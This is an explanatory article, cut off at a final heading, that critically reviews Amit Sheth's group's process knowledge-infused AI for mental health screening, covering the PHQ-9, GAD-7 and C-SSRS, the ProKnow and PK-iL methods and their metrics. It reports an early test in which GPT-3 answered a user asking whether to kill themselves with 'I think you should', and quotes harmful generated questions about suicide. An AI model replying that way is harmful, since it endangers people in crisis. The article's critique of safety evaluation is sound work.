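# Process knowledge-infused AI: Amit Sheth and coauthors on safe and explainable mental health systems

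## The 2022 argument for building clinical procedure into AI

Process knowledge-infused AI is an approach to building AI systems for medicine and other sensitive settings. The system follows the ordered procedure a human expert would follow instead of relying only on patterns in its training data. Amit Sheth, founding director of the AI Institute of South Carolina, made the case for it in *Process Knowledge-Infused AI* (2022) with recent doctoral graduate Manas Gaur, Sheth's doctoral student Kaushik Roy, and two other coauthors. They were concerned that language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, could generate fluent questions that no clinician would ask a patient. They proposed constraining these models with the questionnaires and guidelines that clinicians already use.

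*ProKnow* (Roy, Rawte and colleagues, 2023) gives as one example of the danger an exchange in which a user asked GPT-3, the model OpenAI released in 2020, whether to kill themselves, and it replied "I think you should". The exchange comes from Nabla, a Paris health technology company, and the AI Incident Database dates it to 27 October 2020. *Doctor GPT-3*, Nabla's account by Riera, Rousseau and Baudelaire, describes a trial of the model, not a service for patients. Nabla's doctors and engineers gave GPT-3 tasks ranging from booking appointments to diagnosis, knowing that OpenAI's guidelines listed diagnosis as an unsupported use. The model offered a 7pm slot despite a patient's 6pm constraint, and it missed a pulmonary embolism. The testers worried that a tired doctor might trust its wrong answers because they were often perfectly grammatical. They contrasted it with Eliza, a 1966 program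 that replied by pattern-matching rules, so its makers controlled everything it could say.

Nabla's worst case was a bad answer, while Sheth's group works mostly on the bad questions that models generate for patients. In one of their later examples, a model without clinical constraints generates "Did you check your dopamine?" after a patient reports little interest or pleasure in doing anything.

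### Three questionnaires and what they can settle

The mental health side of the argument rests on three clinical instruments. On the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), patients rate how often they have been bothered by nine symptoms of depression, including low interest, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead, over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total score ranges from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20, partly because clinicians can remember those numbers. The Generalized Anxiety Disorder questionnaire (GAD-7) works the same way with seven symptoms of anxiety, for a total score of 0 to 21. Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized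 Anxiety Disorder*, suggested thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 for mild, moderate and severe anxiety.

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) is structured differently. The full scale has 18 items in four sections, according to the systematic review *Instruments to assess suicide risk*. The current short screener in Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* has six yes/no questions. The interviewer asks everyone the first two, about wishing to be dead and about actual thoughts of killing oneself. If the answer to question 2 is yes, the interviewer asks about method, intent and plan before moving to question 6, about past actions or preparations. Otherwise, the interviewer skips to question 6. The result is a low, moderate or high risk category rather than a total score.

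None of these results is a diagnosis. In the PHQ-9 validation study, mental health professionals interviewed 580 patients without seeing their scores. Of the 103 patients who had scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had another depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Kroenke and colleagues also expected the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before diagnosing anyone. Similarly, 29% of patients who scored 10 or more on the GAD-7 had generalized anxiety disorder. Kohrt, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Is there a mental health diagnostic crisis in primary care?*, cite pooled data in which 24% of people score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but 12% are found to have depression in structured clinical interviews. They compare the questionnaire to a thermometer, which registers a fever without identifying the illness. The US Preventive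 Services Task Force, in its *Final Recommendation Statement*, recommends screening adults for depression and calls for further evaluation of everyone who screens positive. It found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening for suicide risk.

Sheth and colleagues describe the GAD-7 and PHQ-9 as guidelines for checking whether a user has an anxiety disorder or clinical depression, but neither questionnaire can settle that. The PHQ-9 produces false positives even when an AI system administers it without error.

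### Order as a kind of knowledge

The article defines process knowledge as an ordered set of information that corresponds to an evidence-based guideline or to the categories in which experts understand their field. In practice, it means the steps or questions an expert goes through to reach a decision. The authors distinguish it from the resources that AI researchers usually mean by "knowledge". A knowledge graph stores facts as a network of linked concepts. Their example is SNOMED-CT, a clinical terminology that a system can use to connect a phrase in someone's post with a medical concept. Nothing in such a graph determines which question comes first, and the same is true of a semantic lexicon, which they treat as a flattened graph. Ontologies, which add classes and constraints, are harder to separate from process knowledge, because the authors concede that an ontology can enforce an order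 if someone defines one in it. The distinction seems to depend more on what people usually put into these resources than on what the resources could hold.

The idea belongs to a larger programme that Sheth calls knowledge-infused learning, which builds explicit knowledge into neural networks, whether vocabulary, common sense, domain facts, constraints or procedures. Here the procedure is the guideline that annotators follow when they label texts. Normally the model is trained only on the texts and labels and has to infer the rule from them. Sheth and colleagues want to train it on the guideline as well, so that it learns the rule the annotators applied.

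Sheth and his coauthors draw the GAD-7 as a flat list and the C-SSRS as a flow chart, and the difference matters more than they suggest. In the C-SSRS, the answer to question 2 determines which questions follow. The GAD-7 score is the sum of seven answers, so their order doesn't affect it. The team had to add an ordered process to the GAD-7 because it didn't already have one.

### The rule chain

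What they added is a pair of labels for every question: a tag, which gives its type, and a rank, which gives its place in the sequence. A language model generates its next question according to P(Qₖ₊₁ | Qₖ), the probability of a question given the previous accepted one. The authors bring the tag into this calculation, so that the model can learn to follow a yes/no question with one about frequency, then causes, then remedies, then other information. Mental health professionals supplied the tags and ranks, and put in order a stock of candidate questions from Google and Bing. For the GAD-7 item on feeling nervous, anxious or on edge, Sheth and colleagues give this sequence:

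| Rank | Tag | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes/no | Do you feel nervous, anxious or on edge? |
| 2 | Degree/frequency | How likely are you to feel this way? |
| 3 | Causes | Any ideas on what may be causing this? |
| 4 | Remedies | Have you tried any remedies to feel less nervous? |
| 5 | Other symptoms or information | Are you also feeling any other symptoms, such as jitters or dread? |

This is a sensible interview, and a clinician can learn things from the five replies that a score leaves out. But it is no longer the GAD-7, which covers only the symptom and how often it occurs. The reworded frequency question, "How likely are you to feel this way?", also does not elicit the number of days in the last two weeks, which is needed to score the item from 0 to 3. The list has no rule for a "no" answer, since the first rule covers only a "yes".

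Sheth and his coauthors make the same case for diet. A recommender that checks only a daily carbohydrate limit could offer a person with type 1 diabetes a dish full of added sugar. A built-in dietary guideline would rule that dish out.

### Explanation, safety and uncertainty

The article makes three claims for systems of this kind and tends to run them together. They need different evidence.

The article's claim about explanation is the best supported. User-level explainability means explaining an output in concepts its user already works with, such as a clinician's symptom list, instead of the internals of the model. In the article's example, a system marks the phrases in a person's post that answer C-SSRS questions, then follows the yes and no branches to a severity label. A clinician can retrace that path and document that the assessment followed the guideline. Sheth and coauthors suggest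 decision trees or random forests for such tasks because they make the structure of a decision explicit. A later classifier, in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* (2023), likewise derives its label from the conditions a text meets. However, the path explains only how the answers lead to the label. A neural network still determines whether a phrase counts as a yes, and that step remains as opaque as before, although the clinician can see the highlighted phrase and disagree with how it was classified.

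The guideline is meant to improve safety by acting as a filter. The system compares each generated question with the C-SSRS before the patient sees it and withholds any that don't fit. This should catch the question about dopamine, but it does not stop a question that fits the guideline and is asked at a terrible moment.

"Uncertainty" covers two separate things in the article. One is missing information. A post gives a partial picture of its writer, and a procedure shows which questions remain open, so the system can ask a follow-up question instead of guessing. The other is disagreement between experts over the right label, and here a questionnaire is little help. For that the authors propose a perceived risk measure with two parts:

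- The penalty is the number of samples the model misclassifies, divided by the number on which the annotators disagree.
- The benefit is the number of samples on which the model's label matches at least one annotator's, divided by the number of annotators.

It is fair to treat a model's error as worse where experts are unanimous than where they disagree, but the arithmetic is odd. Suppose three annotators disagree on 20 of 100 posts, and a model gets 10 posts wrong and matches at least one annotator on 95. The penalty is 10/20, or 0.5, and the benefit is 95/3, or about 31.7. With twice as many posts and the same rates, the benefit doubles but the penalty stays at 0.5. If the annotators never disagree, the penalty is undefined. The article also gives no rule for combining the two numbers.

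The logical agreement measure concerns the sequence of questions. It uses RoBERTa, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The score is the share of generated questions that entail an earlier one, so three out of five gives 0.6. It is unclear why this would track clinical order. A question about remedies does not entail a question about causes, yet the rule chain puts them next to each other. A model that asked the same question five times should also score 0.8. The team seems to have had trouble with entailment too. Roy and colleagues found RoBERTa's performance on it unstable, got poor results on their own data, and asked annotators to rank the questions by hand.

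### What a fixed order can secure

Sheth and colleagues illustrate their 2022 argument with diagrams and examples but report no experiment of their own. Part of the argument holds without one. A system that has to work through a fixed list will not leave out suicidal thoughts because the conversation drifted elsewhere, and it produces a record that a supervisor can check against the guideline, question by question. Free conversation with a language model guarantees neither. However, the coverage depends on how reliably the software enforces the list. A model can learn to follow the article's rule chain and can still fail to follow it at times.

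Interpreting the answers correctly is a separate skill from following the procedure. People rarely answer a question about suicide with a clear yes or no. Someone might say that they don't want to die exactly, they just don't want to be here. If a system takes that as a no to question 2 of the C-SSRS, it skips the questions on method, intent and plan, and the record still shows that it followed the procedure correctly. The branching makes the C-SSRS the best example of process knowledge, but it also makes a misreading more serious than on the GAD-7, where one misread item changes the score by at most three points.

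The order of the screening questions also doesn't specify a good response to distress. Columbia's primary care version of the screener prints a possible response protocol below the six questions. The protocol lists a referral for some answers and a consultation plus safety precautions for others, and a clinic needs staff to carry it out. In Nabla's test, the user asked the question and the reply was harmful, and the 2022 rule chain has no rule for that situation. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) wanted experts to agree first on which questions a chatbot may answer at each level of risk, with the very-high-risk ones off limits to everybody.

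## The ProKnow experiment on generating diagnostic questions

The 2022 argument came without an experiment, and Roy and colleagues ran one in ProKnow. They turned the rule chain into a dataset of ordered questions, ProKnow-data, and wrote an algorithm, ProKnow-algo, that pushes a language model to follow that order. They then compared four models with and without the algorithm. The experiment used only text, with no patients answering the generated questions, and the main results rest on three measures that the team devised.

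### From search engines to psychiatrists

The team started from the 16 items of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. For each item they collected 120 related questions that people ask on Google and Bing, 1,920 in all. Students with experience in mental health research cut these to about 40 per item. One senior psychiatrist and two residents from different hospitals then judged which of the remaining 640 or so questions were relevant and in what order a clinician should ask them.

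At first, the senior psychiatrist's agreement with the two residents was below the threshold the clinicians had set. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 and 0.713. Agreement on the order of the questions, measured on a similar scale by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 and 0.667. The senior psychiatrist then wrote an annotation guideline based on the SCID, a structured interview that clinicians use to make psychiatric diagnoses. The students gathered a new set of 640 questions with the senior psychiatrist's notes on context. Kappa rose to 0.805 and 0.811, and alpha rose to 0.733 and 0.748.

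That is respectable agreement, and few datasets of this kind have had as much attention from psychiatrists. But the cause of the improvement is unclear, because both the questions and the instructions changed between rounds. Each score also compares a resident with the person who wrote the guideline, and Roy and colleagues don't report how well the residents agreed with each other. They also describe the division of work inconsistently: the residents judge relevance and order in the account of the annotation, but in the formal definition of the dataset they supply the follow-up questions and the senior psychiatrist supplies the tags and ranks.

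Since 640 questions are too few to train a language model, the team used a paraphrasing model built on Google's T5 language model to expand them to 800,000 items, about 1,250 for each question a psychiatrist saw. The paraphrases vary the wording but add no clinical knowledge, and Roy and colleagues report no clinical check of them. They also don't say whether they kept all paraphrases of a question together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the training data contained near-copies of the test questions.

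### Four scores for the next question

ProKnow-algo works on top of a language model. The model proposes candidates for the next question, and the algorithm scores each of them in four ways:

- Model probability is P(Qₖ₊₁ | Qₖ), the language model's own estimate, as in the 2022 article.
- Tag and rank, TR(Qₖ₊₁) − TR(Qₖ), is the distance the candidate moves along the rule chain.
- Knowledge-base similarity, Sim(Qₖ₊₁, KB), compares the candidate with mental health concepts, which the team took partly from headings on Mayo Clinic web pages.
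- The safety lexicon score, Qₖ₊₁ ∩ L, is the overlap between the candidate and L, a list of clinical terms built from the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 with clinicians' help.

The candidate with the highest sum becomes the next question. Roy and colleagues also describe the extra scores as a penalty during training, so that the model learns to avoid questions that break the procedure.

The team can't have run the algorithm exactly as printed. If TR is the rank, a candidate at rank 5 gains more than a candidate at rank 2, so after the opening yes/no question the algorithm would favour jumping to the end of the chain. The four scores have no weights, although a gain in rank can be as large as 4 and a probability can't exceed 1. The lexicon step picks the candidate that overlaps least with the clinical terms, even though the lexicon's stated purpose is to get those terms into the question.

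In one example of the intended effect, a patient reports little interest or pleasure in doing anything. Without ProKnow-algo, the top three candidates from one of the team's models are the question about dopamine quoted earlier, "Do you feel your brain is affected?" and "Did you intend to indulge in risky behaviors?" With the algorithm, they are "What does lack of pleasure mean to you?", "Do you feel little pleasure doing things you used to enjoy?" and a question about how long the loss of interest has lasted.

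The second set is clearly better, even though one of its questions asks the patient to confirm what they have just said. The question about risky behaviours is less clearly bad than the other two rejected questions. It is clumsy, but a clinician might well ask something like it to rule out a history of mania.

In another, less favorable example, a user is bothered by trouble concentrating while reading the newspaper or watching television, which is an item on the PHQ-9. After further training on ProKnow-data, the T5 model responds with questions about sleep and ends by offering information on "the 5 major sleep disorder types". With ProKnow-algo, it asks how many hours the user sleeps, whether they are still tired, how long they have had difficulties and whether they have a diagnosed sleep disorder. Roy and colleagues present this as process-guided generation. The sequence is more sensible,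 but it still addresses sleep rather than the user's trouble concentrating.

### What the team measured

Average unsafe matches (AUM) is the safety measure. Roy and colleagues describe it as the number of phrases in a generated question that have no exact or partial match in the safety lexicon, averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. Average knowledge context matches (AKCM) compares a question's content with concepts in the knowledge base. Higher scores are better, although Roy and colleagues warn that adding one meaningful concept can raise the score without improving the model.

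Average square rank error (ASRE) measures order. For each question, take the difference between its proper rank and its actual position, square it, and average over the sequence:

ASRE = Σ(R(xᵢ) − i)² / |S|

Here R(xᵢ) is the rank of the question in position i, and |S| is the number of questions. For the order Q2, Q1, Q3, Q4, the score is ((2 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The correct order scores 0 and a complete reversal scores 5, although the team gives the range as 0 to 1. The ranks come from a classifier trained on ProKnow-data, so its mistakes affect the score.

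The team tested four models. Two already existed: the original transformer (the 2017 neural network design that most later language models build on) and the fine-tuned T5. The team designed the other two, QG-LSTM, which uses an older kind of recurrent network, and QG-T, which uses transformers. In both, one component generates the first word of each question and decides when the list is finished, and another generates the remaining words. Each cell below gives the score without ProKnow-algo, then with it.

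| Model | AUM (lower is better) | AKCM (higher is better) | ASRE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.2 → 0.306 | 1.0 → 1.522 | 0.0134 → 0.0001088 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 2.0 → 0.171 | 1.0 → 1.412 | 0.008 → 0.000124 |
| QG-LSTM | 1.167 → 0.106 | 1.0 → 1.123 | 0.007 → 0.000453 |
| QG-T | 1.32 → 0.133 | 1.0 → 1.273 | 0.006 → 0.000712 |

All the changes in AUM and ASRE were statistically significant over repeated rounds of training, but the AKCM gains were significant only for the transformer and T5. Every model also improved a little on standard measures of word overlap with the reference questions. For example, ROUGE-L rose from 0.71 to 0.77 for T5 and from 0.87 to 0.90 for QG-T.

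The ASRE errors were small even without ProKnow-algo. The worst score without it, 0.0134, is equivalent to one swapped pair of neighbouring questions in about every 37 four-question sequences. If the formula is right, the models had already learned nearly all of the order from training on ordered questions, and ProKnow-algo removed most of the little error that remained.

### Tracing 89%, 96% and 82%

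Roy and colleagues' best-known claim is that ProKnow-algo makes questions 89% safer. The figure almost certainly comes from the drop in AUM, which is 86% for the transformer, 91% for T5, 91% for QG-LSTM and 90% for QG-T, an average of just under 90%. This means the generated questions contained about nine-tenths fewer phrases from outside a word list. It does not measure the share of harmful questions avoided or how patients fared.

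The paper describes its 96% figure in two ways. In the results, it is the reduction in rank error, which the table roughly supports with an average reduction of 95%. In the abstract, it is a reduction in the measure of knowledge capture, but that measure, for which higher is better, rose by an average of 33%.

The 82% figure also has two meanings. The abstract describes it as an average improvement over plain language models on safety, explainability and process, while the results describe it as the share of generated questions that were safe, explainable and in line with clinical guidelines. The second meaning seems more likely, because the changes in the three measures average about 73% and Roy and colleagues report a "negative outcome" the other 18% of the time. They don't say who judged the outputs or how many there were.

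The team's examples of failure are all ranking errors. The system gave "Do you feel nervous?" rank 2, the same as "Do you feel nervous often?", but the first is a yes/no question and belongs at rank 1. It also gave "Do you feel fearful?" rank 2 and "Do you feel nervous a lot?" rank 1, when these should be reversed. The team attributes the errors to wording that differs too much from the training data. Such sensitivity to wording is worrying in a system meant to talk to patients, and it is hard to reconcile with rank errors in the fourth decimal place.

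Sarkar, Gaur and colleagues (2023) gave another set of figures in *A review of the explainability and safety of conversational agents*, putting ProKnow's safety improvement at 85% and its gain in explainability at 23%. Manas Gaur is a coauthor of both articles.

### A lexicon that grades its own work

ProKnow-algo uses the safety lexicon to choose questions, and AUM uses the same lexicon to score them. A large improvement is what one would expect from this arrangement, whether or not the questions become safer. The team's ablation study, which adds the algorithm's scores one at a time, makes the problem easy to see. These are the results for QG-T:

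| Scores in use | AUM | AKCM | ASRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability | 1.32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Plus tag and rank | 1.32 | 1.0 | 0.0007 |
| Plus knowledge base | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.0007 |
| Plus safety lexicon | 0.133 | 1.27 | 0.0007 |

Each measure changes only when the team adds the component that optimises it. AUM, the team's measure of safety, stays at 2.5 for T5 until the team adds the lexicon, then drops to 0.2. For QG-LSTM, it drops from 1.6 to 0.1 at the same step. This fairly demonstrates that each component does its job. It also means that the safety gain came entirely from the lexicon, a word filter, and that following the clinical order, which is the core of the process knowledge idea, had no effect on AUM.

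The ablation doesn't match the main results either. T5's starting AUM is 2.5 in the ablation and 2.0 in the main table, and QG-LSTM's is 1.6 in the ablation and 1.167 in the main table. QG-T's starting ASRE is 0.1 in the ablation and 0.006 in the main table. T5's starting ASRE in the ablation is already 0.0001, so adding tag and rank brings no benefit, but in the main table ProKnow-algo cuts it from 0.008 to 0.000124.

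Roy and colleagues also describe the lexicon inconsistently, which is a more basic problem. They introduce it as a dictionary of terms that a clinician would connect with a condition, and count words such as "anxious", "Prozac" and "panic attacks" as safe. But their formal definition of AUM treats the lexicon as a set of concepts that experts consider *unsafe*. In 2022, Sheth and colleagues had defined a measure of the same name that counts matches with terms for harmful communication, the opposite of counting phrases that don't match clinical terms.

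The examples fit the first reading best, since the team explains that the question about dopamine scored badly because "dopamine" is not in the lexicon. The two rows in the printed sample of the lexicon appear to be swapped, with "melancholy" and "low spirit" under anxiety and "petrified" and "on edge" under depression.

The formulas don't settle the matter, because they can't produce the reported numbers. The one for AUM is

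AUM = (|L ∪ t(x)| − |L ∩ t(x)|) / |L ∪ t(x)|

where t(x) is the set of words in the question. This is the share of all the terms in the lexicon and the question that the two do not have in common, so it can never exceed 1. The tables contain values up to 2.5. Low values are just as implausible. The printed sample of the lexicon has 25 distinct terms, and a ten-word question that matches one of them would score 33/34, or 0.97. To reach T5's 0.171, a question would have to contain most of the lexicon. The formula for AKCM is the share of terms in common, which also has a maximum of 1, yet every score with the algorithm is higher than that. The team must have computed something else, perhaps the raw counts in its verbal description.

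Matching words is a poor test of safety, whichever version of the measure they used. GPT-3's reply "I think you should" in Nabla's test contains no harmful term, so the 2022 version would pass it. The ProKnow version would probably catch it, but would also mark down "Are you safe tonight?" for lacking clinical vocabulary. The lexicon includes "nothing to live for", which could appear in a careful question about suicide or a cruel one.

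AUM also doesn't count questions that a system fails to ask. In the team's demonstration on a Reddit post by someone with depression, the system listed four PHQ-9 items that the post left unanswered: restlessness, appetite, concentration, and thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. It then generated three questions about fidgeting, diet and concentration, which Roy and colleagues label safe, but none about self-harm. A fixed list was appealing because it would prevent this omission, which is probably the worst one a depression screen can make.

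### Measures that clinicians would recognise

Sheth and colleagues argued that standard scores for AI systems, such as precision or the area under the ROC curve, can be hard for physicians to interpret and may have little clinical relevance. They called human evaluation of safety "a mandate". Roy and colleagues involved clinicians in designing the new measures AUM, AKCM and ASRE, and conceded that judging harm from AUM would need expert validation. One of their research questions was whether clinicians would find the explanations better. But they report no clinician ratings of the generated questions, so the safety claim has not yet been tested by the group's own standard.

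Later papers measure safety more directly. *Building Trust in Mental Health Chatbots* (2024) introduces 100 benchmark questions with ideal responses. Five mental health experts reviewed a chatbot's answers, and the assessment used five guideline questions, such as whether the chatbot identifies health risks and stays consistent in critical situations. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) scores six models' responses to high-risk disclosures on behaviours such as acknowledging the risk, showing empathy, referring the person to help and asking a follow-up question. The best model, Claude, averaged 0.88 across five categories, and the model with the highest empathy score came second to last overall.

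These studies assess replies to users rather than diagnostic questions, so their scores can't be compared with ProKnow's. But they support the team's interest in follow-up questions, because an open question can bring out risk factors and keep a person talking until human help arrives. A safe system also needs other behaviours, which the lexicon can't detect.

### Limits and availability

Roy and colleagues acknowledge that generating questions with process knowledge can be slow and take a lot of computation. They tested it only in a closed domain. The dataset took considerable effort to build for depression and anxiety alone, and they expect suicide and schizophrenia to be harder. They accept that a conversation needs safe responses as well as good questions, and they want the dataset used only for research, even though they had a prototype and planned to deploy it with the health provider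 Prisma Health.

Other researchers probably cannot check the results. In the abstract, Roy and colleagues promised to release the data and code "upon acceptance". The article appeared in January 2023, and its data availability statement refers readers to the article, its supplement and the corresponding author. In August 2026, the research group's website at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, still said that they "will" release both. A footnote in the article does link to a spreadsheet with some of the questions.

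Sarkar and colleagues credit ProKnow-data with meeting all four FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. It is findable, because *ProKnow-data* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) is a catalogue record at TIB, a German science library, with a one-sentence description and a permanent identifier. But the record doesn't show that the 800,000 items are usable, and there appears to be no public code or independent reproduction. The code matters more than usual here because the printed formulas don't produce the published scores.

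## Experiments on Reddit posts with expert labels and ratings

The questions in ProKnow-data began as web searches, but Sheth's group also worked with a messier source, Reddit posts in which people describe their own distress. Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues, including Sheth, Gaur and Roy, wanted a system that reads such a post and asks the follow-up questions a clinician would need for triage, the first sorting of patients by urgency (*Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage*, 2022).

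### Three versions of a question generator

The team collected about 21,000 posts from r/depression_help, a support forum, and compared three versions of T5. Model 1 learned to generate questions from a general reading-comprehension dataset. Model 2 also learned from questions that Reddit users had asked in the comments. For Model 3, the team kept only the comments that resembled a question on the PHQ-9.

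Nine questions are too few for that kind of matching, so the team gathered 360 related ones from Google and Bing. Three mental health professionals judged whether they would ask each question and when. Their review left 134 sub-questions, for a total of 143 with the original nine. The team then dropped any Reddit question that scored below 0.60 against its closest match on the list on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

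To score the models, Gupta and colleagues counted the generated questions that were similar enough to an item on the list. At the strictest threshold, 0.7, the best result was 12.74% for Model 3 and 0.20% for Model 1. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, the best results were 9.47% and 0.10%. The team reported the differences as improvements of 12.54% and 9.37%, which are percentage points. Model 2 reached only about 1% on either measure, so nearly all of the gain came from the PHQ-9 filter and little from the forum.

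However, the team filtered Model 3's training data by similarity to the same 143 questions it used for scoring. ProKnow's lexicon has the same problem. The result shows that T5 can learn to imitate a list of questions, but not that the questions it generates suit the person who wrote the post. Similarity is also a crude guide, since the closest match to one generated question, "Wtf?", was "Do you have hope?"

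The team was frank that many of the generated questions were bad. For a post about years of exhaustion, Model 1 produced "What was the estimated dose of suicide?" Model 3 produced a clearly better question for the same post, "How is your sleep quality?", but also one about whether the person had tried exercise, which they had already mentioned. For another person, who had written about being in therapy, it generated a question about whether they had talked to a therapist. The team also marked "Are you in any danger of hurting yourself?" as slightly unsafe. This rating is strange because the question is so close to the last item of the PHQ-9, and it suggests that the team had no settled definition of an unsafe question. They did list a clinically explainable safety metric among the things their task still needed.

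### PRIMATE and what a post already answers

A model that can't tell what a post already says will keep asking about it, even if its questions closely resemble the PHQ-9. Gupta and colleagues therefore built PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts from the same forum, each with nine yes/no labels, one for every PHQ-9 question. "Yes" means the post already answers the question, and questions marked "no" are candidates for follow-up. Five crowd workers labelled the posts, with an initial agreement of 67% on Fleiss' kappa. Agreement rose to 85% after mental health professionals reviewed the labels and suggested improvements.

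The team trained a classifier for each question with BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. These are the results at a decision threshold of 0.5:

| PHQ-9 item | Posts marked "yes" | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 949 | 0.14 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 1,664 | 0.43 |
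| Sleep problems | 374 | 0.62 |
| Tiredness | 686 | 0.41 |
| Appetite | 195 | 0.47 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1,679 | 0.00 |
| Trouble concentrating | 196 | 0.10 |
| Moving slowly or restlessly | 530 | 0.63 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 741 | 0.66 |

The best result is on thoughts of death or self-harm, where a mistake would matter most. The zero for feeling like a failure probably means the classifier answered "yes" to every post, since the team entered 0 wherever the formula would have divided by zero. The weak result on loss of interest is more troubling because that is one of the two core symptoms of depression. The team left for future work the remaining steps, in which the classifier's output would guide a question generator.

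### How PK-iL gets from a post to a label

Process knowledge-infused learning (PK-iL) uses a clinical scale to classify posts instead of generating questions about them. Roy, Gaur and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* as a decision tree based on the C-SSRS. *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations* simplifies the tree to a list of rules and adds the PHQ-9.

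A language model first turns the post and each condition of the scale into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. PK-iL measures the similarity S between the post x and each condition Cⱼ, and compares it with a threshold θⱼ. If the similarity reaches the threshold, the condition counts as met and scores 1. Otherwise, it scores 0. A label applies if the product of its conditions is 1:

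∏ⱼ [S(x, Cⱼ) ≥ θⱼ] = 1

A single 0 rules out a label. Training adjusts only the thresholds, six for the C-SSRS and nine for the PHQ-9, to make the resulting labels match the experts' labels as closely as possible.

Suppose a post gets the following scores, which are invented for illustration:

| C-SSRS condition | Similarity | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 |
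| 2. Active suicidal thoughts | 0.62 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 3. Thoughts of a method | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4. Some intent to act | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5. Specific plan and intent | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 6. Aborted or interrupted attempt | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0 |

"Attempt" requires all six conditions, so its product is 1 × 1 × 0 × 0 × 0 × 0 = 0. "Behavior" requires the first five, and its product is also 0. "Ideation" requires only the first two, so its product is 1 × 1 = 1, and the post gets that label. If the similarity to condition 2 had been 0.54, the label would have been "indication", which requires only condition 1.

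A post's similarity to the phrase "wish to be dead" does not reliably show that the writer has that wish. For example, "I have never wished to be dead" is worded much like the phrase but denies the wish.

The rules also depart from the C-SSRS in a way that could miss people at risk. In the Columbia screener, someone who answers "no" to question 2 is still asked question 6. Under PK-iL's rules, someone who describes a recent attempt but no current thoughts fails condition 2, so the product for "attempt" is 0. The lowest label, "indication", also changed meaning between the two papers. In a worked example from 2022, Roy and colleagues derive it from a "no" on the wish to be dead, but the 2023 paper requires a "yes".

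### Gains in accuracy

The 2022 experiment used existing C-SSRS labels for 448 Reddit users. Roy and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers with PK-iL versions built on the same language models. Each cell below gives the result without PK-iL, then the result with PK-iL using its Gaussian similarity function. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a model separates the classes, and 50% is no better than chance.

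| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 75% → 84% | 69% → 72% |
| XLNet | 70% → 84% | 65% → 71% |
| RoBERTa | 67% → 71% | 62% → 62% |
| T5 | 67% → 75% | 54% → 64% |
| ERNIE | 68% → 80% | 62% → 71% |
| Longformer | 50% → 67% | 38% → 48% |

Accuracy rose for every model. The AUC gains were mostly smaller, and Longformer still separated the classes no better than chance despite gaining 17 points in accuracy. Word2Vec, a 2013 method and by far the simplest of the six, tied for the best accuracy. The team thought training it from scratch on suicide-related posts had helped. They also acknowledged that they had not ruled out other causes of the gains, such as collecting more data.

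The 2023 experiment required knowing which conditions lay behind each expert label, but the original dataset didn't record them. The team had six language models propose labels by comparing each post with the C-SSRS conditions at a fixed similarity threshold of 0.5. Three experts then kept or edited the proposals. They edited more than half, 235 of 448, and these posts became the dataset CSSRS 2.0. The experts' frequent disagreement with the proposed labels is a good reason both to learn the thresholds and to be cautious about similarity.

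PK-iL improved on the ordinary classifiers by up to 14% on CSSRS 2.0 and up to 23% on PRIMATE. The team also posed the same conditions as questions to Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, and applied the same rules to its answers. This approach, which used no learned thresholds, performed best on CSSRS 2.0 and had the highest accuracy on PRIMATE.

Text-Davinci-003, a general model, did well when it worked through a clinical scale. This weakens the case for PK-iL as an algorithm but could support the use of process knowledge, as the team concluded. However, they did not report a test that asked Text-Davinci-003 for a label directly, without the conditions, so it is unclear whether the scale helped.

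### One symptom is not depression

The PRIMATE results have a more basic problem. PK-iL labels a post "depression" if it meets any one of the nine conditions, so a post by a new parent who sleeps badly would get that label. On the PHQ-9, a single symptom scores at most 3 points, and mild depression starts at 5. The diagnostic manual DSM-5 requires at least five of the nine symptoms for a major depressive episode, including low mood or loss of interest.

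The rule probably also makes the task too easy. PRIMATE has no overall depression label, so the team presumably used the same rule to derive one from the nine symptom labels. If so, at least 84% of the posts count as depressed, because 1,679 of the 2,003 have a "yes" for feeling like a failure. A program that always answered "depression" would be right at least that often.

PRIMATE's labels also had a different purpose. PK-iL treats a symptom as present if a post answers the question about it, but a post that reads "I sleep fine" answers the question about sleep by saying there is no problem.

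### What the raters were told

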